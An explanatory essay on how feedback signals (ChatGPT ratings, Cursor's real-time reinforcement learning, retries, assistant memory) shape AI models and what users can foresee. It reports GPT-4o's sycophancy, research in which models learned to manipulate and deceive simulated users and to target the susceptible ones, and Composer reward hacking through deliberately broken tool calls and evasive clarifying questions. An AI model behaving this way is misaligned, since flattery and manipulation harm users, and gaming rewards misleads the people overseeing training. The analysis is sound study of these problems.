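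Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests. The results of the offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. However, none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, but a model can also do harm by praising a well-meaning user's bad plan.

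The A/B tests also looked good, since the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But these tests were weaker evidence than they appeared, because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs ratings and had just trained the model to earn better ones. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, that flaw would have raised its ratings.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

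A later press account, Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, suggests that the warning was more specific. It reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be accurate if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from users than to the doubts of a few experts.

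The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI then watched for two days how people used the model and what they reported. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

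OpenAI published two explanations that week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, published on 2 May, added the details about reward signals and testing.

Neither makes clear what the thumbs had done before. The first describes ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second presents the thumbs signal as an addition. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. People who pressed the buttons during that time couldn't have known when, or whether,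 their ratings began to count as a reward.

Besides rating answers with the thumbs buttons, users shaped GPT-4o by choosing between pairs of answers. The blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed people such pairs millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals were not much better at science or reasoning in the company's own tests, but the Journal's sources credited this training with much of the model's popularity.

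### How a small weight can change the winner

An invented example shows how a useful signal can push a model towards flattery. Suppose that someone asks ChatGPT whether to leave a steady job to sell handmade candles, and the model writes two answers in training. The candid one points out that the candles would have to sell at five times their present rate. The flattering one praises the person's courage and tells them to go for it. The primary signal prefers the candid answer, 0.8 to 0.6. The thumbs signal, which predicts how users would rate each answer, prefers the flattering one, 0.9 to 0.4. If *w* is the weight of the thumbs signal, then:

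total reward = primary score + *w* × thumbs score

| Thumbs weight *w* | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | Flattering |

The flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than the candid one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs, so it wins once *w* is greater than 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. The candid answer's lead on the primary signal is unchanged, but the thumbs score now outweighs it.

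The weight of the primary signal matters too. If *w* stays at 0.3 but the primary signal counts for only 70% of its former value, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says OpenAI applied heavier weights to user satisfaction. But OpenAI published no weights, and its own description fits several possibilities, including a new signal that outweighed an unchanged old one.

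The example can also show how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose that *w* is 0.3, that a memory change letting the model mention personal details happens to help flattering answers by 0.04, and that fresher data helps them by another 0.03. If OpenAI tested each change alone, the candid answer would win by 0.16 with the memory change, 0.17 with the fresher data and 0.05 with the thumbs signal. With all three, the flattering answer would win by 0.02.

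Over many rounds of training, reinforcement learning can turn a lead as small as 0.02 into a large change in behaviour. If the lead always favours flattery, a model that was usually candid can end up usually flattering people. In practice, the change is less abrupt than in the example, because developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point and the scores vary from one question to another.

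### Why no user could have seen it coming

The ratings were mostly sensible. Someone who gets a warm reply to their first poem, or the encouragement they wanted before a job interview, may well press thumbs-up. They are judging whether the answer was good for them at that moment, which is what the button appears to be for. They usually see only one answer, so they can't compare the flattering reply with the candid one they didn't get. If the encouragement was bad advice, they may not find out for months, and by then they are unlikely to change the rating.

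Nor could one person's rating have made a visible difference. Suppose that the thumbs scores in the example came from 1,000 people who rated each kind of answer, so that 900 approved of the flattering one. If one of them had pressed thumbs-down instead, the weight at which flattery wins would have risen from 0.400 to 0.401. With *w* at 0.5, more than 100 people would have had to change their ratings before the candid answer won again. To foresee the outcome, a user would have needed to know how everyone else was rating, how the primary signal scored the same answers, and what weight each signal had. Only OpenAI was in a position to know these things, and it launched the update anyway. (Whether developers can generally foresee such effects is a separate question, which comes later.)

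The harm therefore came from adding up the ratings and from the weight OpenAI gave the total. A YouTube viewer could in principle learn what the "Not interested" button does by pressing it often enough and counting the results, but a ChatGPT user could press thumbs-up a thousand times without learning how millions of users' ratings would change the next model.

A clearer notice might still have changed some ratings. Listeners in the music experiment by Cen and colleagues gave more explicit feedback when they learned it counted. If ChatGPT had told people that their ratings would help set its tone for everyone, some might have hesitated to reward gushing praise. But it isn't obvious how they should have rated a warm answer that was right for them. A person can reasonably want encouragement before an interview without wanting a model that encourages everybody to do everything, and a single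 thumbs up or down can't express both preferences.

The design of the buttons makes the second one harder to express. Frik and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT's feedback interface by Cooper and Zafiroglu, who concluded that it encourages simple, frequent feedback on performance and discourages users from discussing the model together. They also cite a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, in which average scores for language models hid the preferences of minority groups. A majority that enjoys praise can therefore outweigh people who find it unsettling, without either group knowing it.

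Ratings may also miss the most serious cases. When Frik and colleagues asked people to report a potentially harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a reporting form or customer support, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. If ChatGPT's users do the same, a dangerous answer can get fewer thumbs-down ratings than its seriousness warrants, while ordinary flattery still gets thumbs-up.

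### What experiments had shown, and what came later

In November 2024, a few months before the update, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, in situations such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings.

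When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models still learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with the rest. An A/B test could easily miss this. Suppose manipulation raises the thumbs-up rate among the susceptible 2% from 40% to 90% and has no effect on anyone else. The overall rate would then rise by only one percentage point, which would look to the company like a small improvement.

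Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem with more safety training and with another language model that filtered out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The models were much weaker than today's and the users were simulated, so the study showed what could happen but not how often it would. OpenAI's update was a later case with real users, though the sycophancy the company described was cruder than the targeted deception in the experiments.

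Later work helps explain why honest ratings favour agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

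Companies therefore probably couldn't solve the problem just by persuading people to rate more carefully. The participants weren't careless and presumably meant their ratings, but they couldn't see how the answers were affecting them. The hearts that Meta used as a reward had a milder effect of the same kind. Training on implicit feedback, such as accepted edits and regenerated answers, avoids asking people for their opinion but still rewards whatever they respond to.

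### What OpenAI does with ratings now

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had expected the April update to be minor and hadn't announced it in advance, but it said it would now announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

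The last of these promises is the most relevant to predictability. Users can't foresee what their ratings will do to a shared model, but a company can at least tell them what the latest round of training did. Users who know the new version is more likely to agree with them can give its praise less weight or ask it to argue the other side.

OpenAI did not promise in either of its explanations to stop using thumbs as a reward. It said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with answers that please people at first but annoy them later. It will do less about flattery that people continue to enjoy, such as flattery that convinces them they were right in an argument. OpenAI's current policy still allows it to train on rated conversations. It hasn't published how much weight ratings now carry in training, so users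 know roughly as much about the effect of a thumbs-up as they did before the update.

The restored version of GPT-4o had the problem too. To Vima reported that OpenAI later decided to retire the model, partly because the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Some were devoted to it. Fortune (2026) quoted one who felt that other models could say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o had made them feel it. A thumbs-up from this person would have been sincere, and also evidence for keeping the quality that worried OpenAI.

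For its later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI took account of feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, and it let users choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. The effects of these settings are much easier to predict than the effects of a rating. Someone who turns up the warmth can see the difference in the next few answers and turn it down again, and the change doesn't affect the answers given to a stranger who wants blunt criticism of a business plan. But whether a friendly answer is also candid still depends on how OpenAI trains the shared model and how much weight it gives to ratings.

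## Cursor's coding assistant and other systems that learn from retries

People who rate a ChatGPT answer know they are judging it, but programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, can train its models just by working, for example by accepting a suggestion, deleting a function the AI wrote or typing an annoyed reply. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026). Cursor developed its methods for learning from users before the purchase, and it isn't clear whether those methods continue in the same form.

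### How Tab learns when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

One way to do this is to add a filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the person had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor chose to train Tab itself, using reinforcement learning. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one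 and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept a suggestion, then:

expected reward for showing it = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when *p* is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 when *p* is 40% and −0.15 when *p* is 10%. The model learns by varying its behaviour somewhat at random and receiving rewards, without being given these probabilities. Cursor's real reward also depends on how long a suggestion is and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

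The method works properly only with reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects reactions and starts the next round of training within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and people accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions and people would still accept about 30, so they would get about as much help with fewer interruptions.

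A programmer who knew about this training could guess its direction, since accepting a suggestion encourages similar ones and ignoring it discourages them. But people also ignore correct suggestions when they are typing too fast to read them. The simplified reward counts this as a rejection, and slower typists also use the updated model.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's agent, which takes an instruction and reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Companies usually train such agents on simulated programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trained Composer on the reactions of real users.

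In each cycle, software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. It then runs tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The cycle takes about five hours, so the assistant may change within a single day.

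Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes, but they don list every reaction that counts or how much each one counts. They judged the results partly by whether edits stayed in the code and whether users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time people wait for a response, fell by 10.3%.

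These gains are small for any one person. If people had been keeping 800 of every 1,000 edits, a relative rise of 2.28% would mean they kept about 18 more. A programmer who deletes one bad edit can't see what the deletion changed, just as a ChatGPT user can't see the effect of a single thumbs-up.

Individual reactions are also hard to interpret. Someone may delete good code because a client cancelled the feature. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is noisy and say that training needs large batches of data to make progress. Large batches help with accidents like the cancelled feature, which are about as likely to affect one kind of edit as another, but not with systematic errors. If programmers tend to keep code with a security flaw because they don't notice the flaw, training on more data will only reward such code more consistently.

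### What Composer learned by accident

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was then never penalized for failing.

Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. Trying has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call is left out of the training data and in effect earns 0. Broken calls could spread without Cursor rewarding them, because training made failed attempts less likely and so made everything else Composer might do in that situation more likely, including breaking the call.

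Users who were unhappy with a failed task presumably wanted Composer to do it properly next time, but their reactions taught it to keep its failures out of the data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. If a broken call also earns −1, then trying, at −0.6, is the better choice. Cursor has since given its models more specific correction. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 received written feedback as well as a reward when it made an incorrect tool call during training.

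In the second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This was harder to spot because programmers want an agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, so anyone who received one of these questions could reasonably have taken it for carefulness. A quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse option, however often Composer did it, and without a fix it would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

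Here the users had rejected bad edits, and Composer learned to avoid edits that people might reject. This can even make a model look better on some measures. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits and people keep 80. If it stops making the 20 riskiest, of which people would have kept 10, they will keep 70 out of 80. The share of edits kept rises from 80% to 87.5%, even though programmers lose ten useful edits. There is no sign that Composer 1.5's gains came about this way, but a company that tracked only the share of edits kept could miss the problem.

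### What "regenerate" can mean

Chatbots commonly have a button that produces a new answer to the same request. A user might press it because the first answer was wrong, to see whether the second answer matches it, or to get more options for a bakery name. A user who wants more options may have liked the first answer and may still use it.

Regeneration can be a misleading signal even if people are much more likely to regenerate a bad answer than a good one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are good and 100 are bad, and that people regenerate 10% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. They will regenerate 90 good answers and 60 bad ones. A system that treats every regeneration as a sign that the answer was bad will be wrong in 90 of 150 cases, or 60% of the time.

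Researchers tend to treat a repeated request as a complaint. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) counts "Repeat or Rephrase" as one of four kinds of negative feedback in conversations. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a program that interprets users' reactions, and later versions of the program score a repeated request as a clear no. This makes sense when someone has typed the same request twice, but it is less safe when they have only pressed a retry button.

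Kongsilp's system also learned from retries. When the system judged that the model had failed a shopping task, the model tried again with a hint. If the user seemed satisfied with the second attempt, training made the model favour it over the first. If a chatbot learned this way from every regenerated answer, people who regenerated an answer to get more bakery names would train it to treat its first suggestions as bad.

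A company could reduce the ambiguity by asking people why they pressed retry, perhaps with a short menu offering "It was wrong", "It was too long" and "I just want another". The menu would make the feedback explicit and show people that a retry can count as a judgement. Many would ignore it, though, and the company would have to decide how to interpret that. It could also look at what people do next, since someone who sees the second answer and then copies the first probably had no complaint about the first.

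### How much a reaction reveals

A retry without an explanation gives a system much less information than a correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the difference by adding errors to good answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a detail that made a command safe. They asked two language models to improve the answers, with varying amounts of feedback. Another model judged whether the added error had been removed.

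| Feedback the model received | Larger model fixed the error | Smaller model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Pressing "regenerate" corresponds at best to the second row. It helps, particularly with a weaker model, but typing a sentence about the problem helps more.

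The researchers also used 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations. With the user's feedback, the larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases, up from 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53%, up from 26%. These figures are less certain than those for planted errors because people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with it less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

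Before this test, the researchers used a language model to remove feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone who asks the same question, which left only 47.9% of it. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That is useful to remember about this user, but a shared model that learned from it might start leaving cheese out of everyone's pasta recipes. The user has no way to say whether the feedback should apply only to them or to everyone, and probably hasn't considered that it could affect other people.

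Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that earlier work underrated this kind of feedback because of how it compared answers. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed a real user's problem, an AI judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge seemed to favour changes in style over corrections of substance. This may explain part of the disappointing result in Liu, Zhang and Choi's study of chatbot conversations. It doesn't explain all of it, because they also trained models on the feedback, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise single answers.

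### When learning from reactions makes a model worse

Kongsilp did train models on reactions. A small language model did 30 tasks a day, and each night it was trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The users were simulated, and some of the 127 runs lasted a simulated year. Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy what a customer had asked for.

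When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14.

A separate program that interpreted the customer's reactions did well in two of five runs and badly in the other three. In one run, a customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The program gave this exchange its top rating, so the model trained on its own failure. In the three bad runs, one to three polite goodbyes like this on the first night were enough to bring the model's score down to between 0 and 3. The model more or less stopped buying things, and its score never recovered. The other two runs ended with scores of 55 and 57.

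The customers who said "thank you so much for trying" were only being polite, and they would not have expected their thanks to teach the shopping assistant to avoid making purchases.

Kongsilp then built a version that first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook polite complaints and goodbyes for success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% before. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The model was now learning from only about two attempts a day, however. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

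A second benchmark tested what happens when customers can't tell whether the job was done. The model handled airline and shop enquiries, and whether it had succeeded depended on a database the customer never saw. The program read the customers' thanks correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it anyway. The larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% in a month. Even training on true outcomes lowered its score to 13%, partly because most of the successful examples came from airline tasks and its other skills declined.

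In the shop, models that learned from a larger share of failed attempts tended to end up worse (a correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs). This correlation is partly circular, since a model that has stopped buying has only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because the runs all started at about the same level. The reaction-reading program let in a failure that night in seven runs, and six of those runs ended with a score between 0 and 3.

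These models are tiny compared with Composer 2, which has about a trillion adjustable numbers according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A few bad examples would have almost no effect among the billions of tokens in each of Cursor's cycles. The limits on what users can see are harder to avoid. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do rather than what they say, because actions don't involve politeness. Cursor already does this when it checks whether an edit stays in the code. But a programmer can keep faulty code without noticing the fault, just as an airline customer can thank an agent without knowing that the agent never cancelled the flight.

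Longer tasks could make this better or worse. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours. They expect feedback to come less often but be clearer, because people will be judging a finished result. But while a programmer can easily tell whether a finished app opens, checking the thousands of lines of code behind it takes much longer, and people may keep most of the code without reading it.

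### What Cursor tells its users

The main choice Cursor offered its users was a setting called Privacy Mode, which stopped the company from training on their data. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, as it stood in June 2026, said that when the setting is off, the company may use prompts, code and "editor actions" to improve its features and train its models. A careful reader could infer that accepting or deleting a suggestion counts as an editor action, but the overview didn't explain that such actions can become rewards, or that a new model might follow within hours. Cursor explained this in the research posts by Jackson and his colleagues, but someone deciding whether to turn on Privacy Mode would have had to look for them.

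Other companies' coding tools give people a similar choice. Anthropic uses coding sessions from personal accounts to improve its models if the user allows it. JetBrains, which makes programming software, is more explicit about what users can't undo. After someone stops sharing data, the company keeps what it has for a year and can keep training on it during that time. It may continue to use a model trained on the data even after deleting the data.

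Data can also end up in places people don't expect. In November 2026, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* disclosed that an attacker had copied records of coding sessions from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks, an outside supplier. The records, most of them from 2025, came from people who weren't using Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train on them. The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of those users, but a few records contained passwords or access keys, which the attacker used to get into other systems. The record of a programmer's reaction may therefore stay on a server for a year or more, even if the reaction influences the model the same afternoon.

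### Does anyone need to understand the loop?

When people can predict what their feedback will do, they can choose whether and how to give it. That standard is hard to apply to a programmer who deletes a broken function, because they have to delete it whatever the model learns. Their only real choice is whether to let Cursor learn from their work at all.

For this kind of signal, predictability could still mean knowing which actions count, roughly in which direction they change the model, and whether they affect other people. A programmer who knew this might turn on Privacy Mode before spending a day deliberately breaking code to test an alarm. Programmers would also benefit from hearing what the model had recently learned. If Cursor had told users that Composer was asking too many questions because of a fault in its training, they could have told it to go ahead with the edit.

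There is a good argument that programmers don't need to predict what their feedback will do. They want code that works, and they show whether they got it by keeping or deleting what the assistant writes. They don't have to understand reinforcement learning to benefit, any more than drivers have to understand how a navigation app learns about traffic from their phones. Asking them to consider what each deletion teaches would waste their time and might make their behaviour less natural, and so less informative. Jackson and colleagues add that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done will object. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better "by definition".

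The A/B results support this argument up to a point. Edits lasted longer and fewer people complained, without anyone having to learn how the system worked. But the argument depends on a condition, and twice Composer learned to avoid a penalty without doing what users wanted. Cursor's engineers had to work out what had gone wrong and change how they calculated the reward. They could because they knew the formula and could watch the editing rate across all users. An individual programmer saw only an assistant that asked a lot of questions, and answering them did nothing to discourage it from asking more.

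## Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Someone who tells ChatGPT that they are vegetarian can often find that fact in plain English on a settings page and delete it, whereas programmers who use Cursor can't look up what their deletions have taught its models. Memory changes only the answers that one user gets, not the shared model, so it might seem the easiest kind of feedback to predict.

### How a remark reaches a later conversation

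A language model doesn't carry anything over from one conversation to the next, so the assistant's software has to supply any memories again. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest arrangement, in which the software puts everything it has stored in front of each new question:

prompt = stored memories + new question

A long history won't fit into one prompt, so the software may condense old chats into a summary, or search them and add only what seems relevant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine these methods in different ways.

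People can ask ChatGPT to save a detail, and it also saves details without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the newer version of memory continually updates a broad summary of the person, while the older one keeps a list of separate items. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for personal context only when this seems likely to improve the answer.

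Claude sorts its memories into topics and updates them during a conversation, so if someone mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account in the next conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* also describes a separate tool that lets paying users search their old chats. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics. It never saves certain facts, such as a person's immigration status, even on request.

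Gemini stores people's instructions, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", and separately generates what Google calls "personalised insights" from their past chats. These insights can include sensitive information. In November 2026, Google added a page that sorts what Gemini has stored into categories such as work, relationships and interests (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*).

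Memory is mostly implicit feedback, since most memories don't begin with a request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), by Dash, Wu and colleagues, examined 2,050 memories in ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people and found that only 4% followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

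Dash and colleagues found that 84% of ChatGPT's memories were directly grounded in what the person had said. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions, and ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants. OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless someone asked. The figures for sensitive content are approximate, because a language model labelled the memories and agreed with human checkers on personal data only 74% of the time.

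### A vegetarian plans a weekend in Lisbon

Suppose someone mentions being vegetarian while asking ChatGPT for a quick dinner idea, and ChatGPT saves this. Three months later, they ask what to do with two days in Lisbon. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search, so the answer might include restaurants with good vegetarian food. Most vegetarians would welcome that, and it saves them from repeating themselves.

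The same memory can also make the answer worse. ChatGPT might leave out a famous food market because most of the stalls sell fish, even though the person would have enjoyed walking around it. Or the trip might be for the person's parents, who eat meat. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often apply a user's traits to other people. On average, the models failed 45% of the test cases designed to provoke this mistake.

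The memory might also be out of date or wrong from the start. A person who gave up meat for a month, or who was cooking for a vegetarian friend, could end up with a permanent note about their diet. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, 14 people reviewed their ChatGPT memories. They generally found the memories accurate, but several noticed some that were outdated or came from one-off conversations.

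The vegetarian can predict that the memory will push answers towards vegetarian food, and that it will affect only their own answers unless they share the account or let OpenAI train on their chats. They can't predict how strong the effect will be, because that depends on whether the software retrieves the memory and how much weight the model gives it. It is also hard to know how long the effect will last. A saved memory can stay until someone deletes it, but ChatGPT may at any time revise what it has inferred from past chats.

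It isn't even obvious whether Claude would save the remark as a memory, because people avoid meat for reasons of taste, health or religion, and Claude's memory leaves out health and religion by default.

### Seeing what the assistant used

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary or drawn from sources that it doesn't display individually. Claude's settings come closer to a full list, since Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears under "Topics". But Claude can also find facts by searching old chats, which aren't part of that list.

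Asking an assistant what it remembers can't replace a list of its stored memories. Ellis (2026) reports in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that Gemini answers this question inconsistently and doesn't always reveal how much it has stored.

Finding out which memory shaped a particular answer is even harder. ChatGPT may show "Sources" below a response, such as an old chat or an email, but OpenAI warns that these may not include every factor. Claude links to past conversations when it refers to them. Gemini can show a label when it has used saved information, but the label is occasionally wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Even when the label is correct, people can't tell from it what the answer would have been without the memory.

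People can check this by asking again without memory. Gemini has a "Try without personalization" option, and ChatGPT lets people start a temporary chat that ignores their memories. If the fish market appears only in the answer without memory, the diet may be the reason. But assistants can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the market appears in 60% of answers, with or without memory. Then in 24% of single comparisons (0.4 × 0.6), it will appear only in the answer without memory, wrongly suggesting that memory caused the omission. The traveller would have to repeat the comparison several times to be reasonably sure.

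### Why a deleted fact can come back

A fact may be in a memory, in the chat where the person first mentioned it, and in later answers that relied on it. Each company has its own rules about what a deletion removes.

| Assistant | Effect of deleting a chat on memories from it | What else the person may need to do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separately saved memory may remain | Delete the saved memory, correct the summary, and remove the fact from other chats, files and connected apps |
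| Claude | Memories remain | Delete the memories themselves |
| Gemini | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers | Delete other chats that contain the fact and disconnect any app that contains it |

Claude's rule used to be the opposite. In the older version of its memory, which some business customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes it from the summary. Anyone who still relies on that rule in the newer version could leave behind memories they think they have deleted.

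Some controls do less than their names suggest. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off leaves old chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the person turns memory back on. According to Google, deleting an email from a connected account may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives examples of assistants that failed to forget information. She told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget what she had said, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain a piece of sensitive information, and she had also removed the information from its saved memories, but Copilot referred to it again because it was still in the chat history. These individual demonstrations don't show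 how often deletion fails.

Deleting the original message isn't enough either, because the assistant's replies can give the fact away. Suppose the vegetarian's remark leads an assistant to suggest a lentil curry, and the curry leads it to put tofu on a shopping list. If the person deletes the remark, a model can still guess their diet from the curry and the list. Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion more strictly:

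messages to delete = the original message + every reply written with it in the prompt + every reply written with those replies in the prompt, and so on

This removes every reply that the remark could have influenced, but it can remove much that the person wanted to keep. If each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, deleting the first message means deleting every reply after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces this loss by putting only the most relevant past messages into each prompt and recording which ones it used. In her experiments, it deleted most of what it should have and still answered well from the rest.

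Current products can leave smaller traces. After Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats, it couldn't give the number, but it remembered that she had changed something about cats.

### Does memory make answers worse?

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 invented cases, each with a set of memories and a question. In 200 cases, the memories were irrelevant to the question. In another 200, a stored belief or trait might lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. The other 100 tested whether the model used a memory when it should.

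The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for useful memories. Ordinary users would see errors less often, because the researchers used a computer search to find cases that caused models to fail. For the first two kinds, they also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If errors were independent and equally likely in every case, a model that misused memory in 22% of its answers would fail 53% of the cases.

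The memories caused many of the failures. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, failures from irrelevant memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. Switching memory off also substantially reduced sycophancy.

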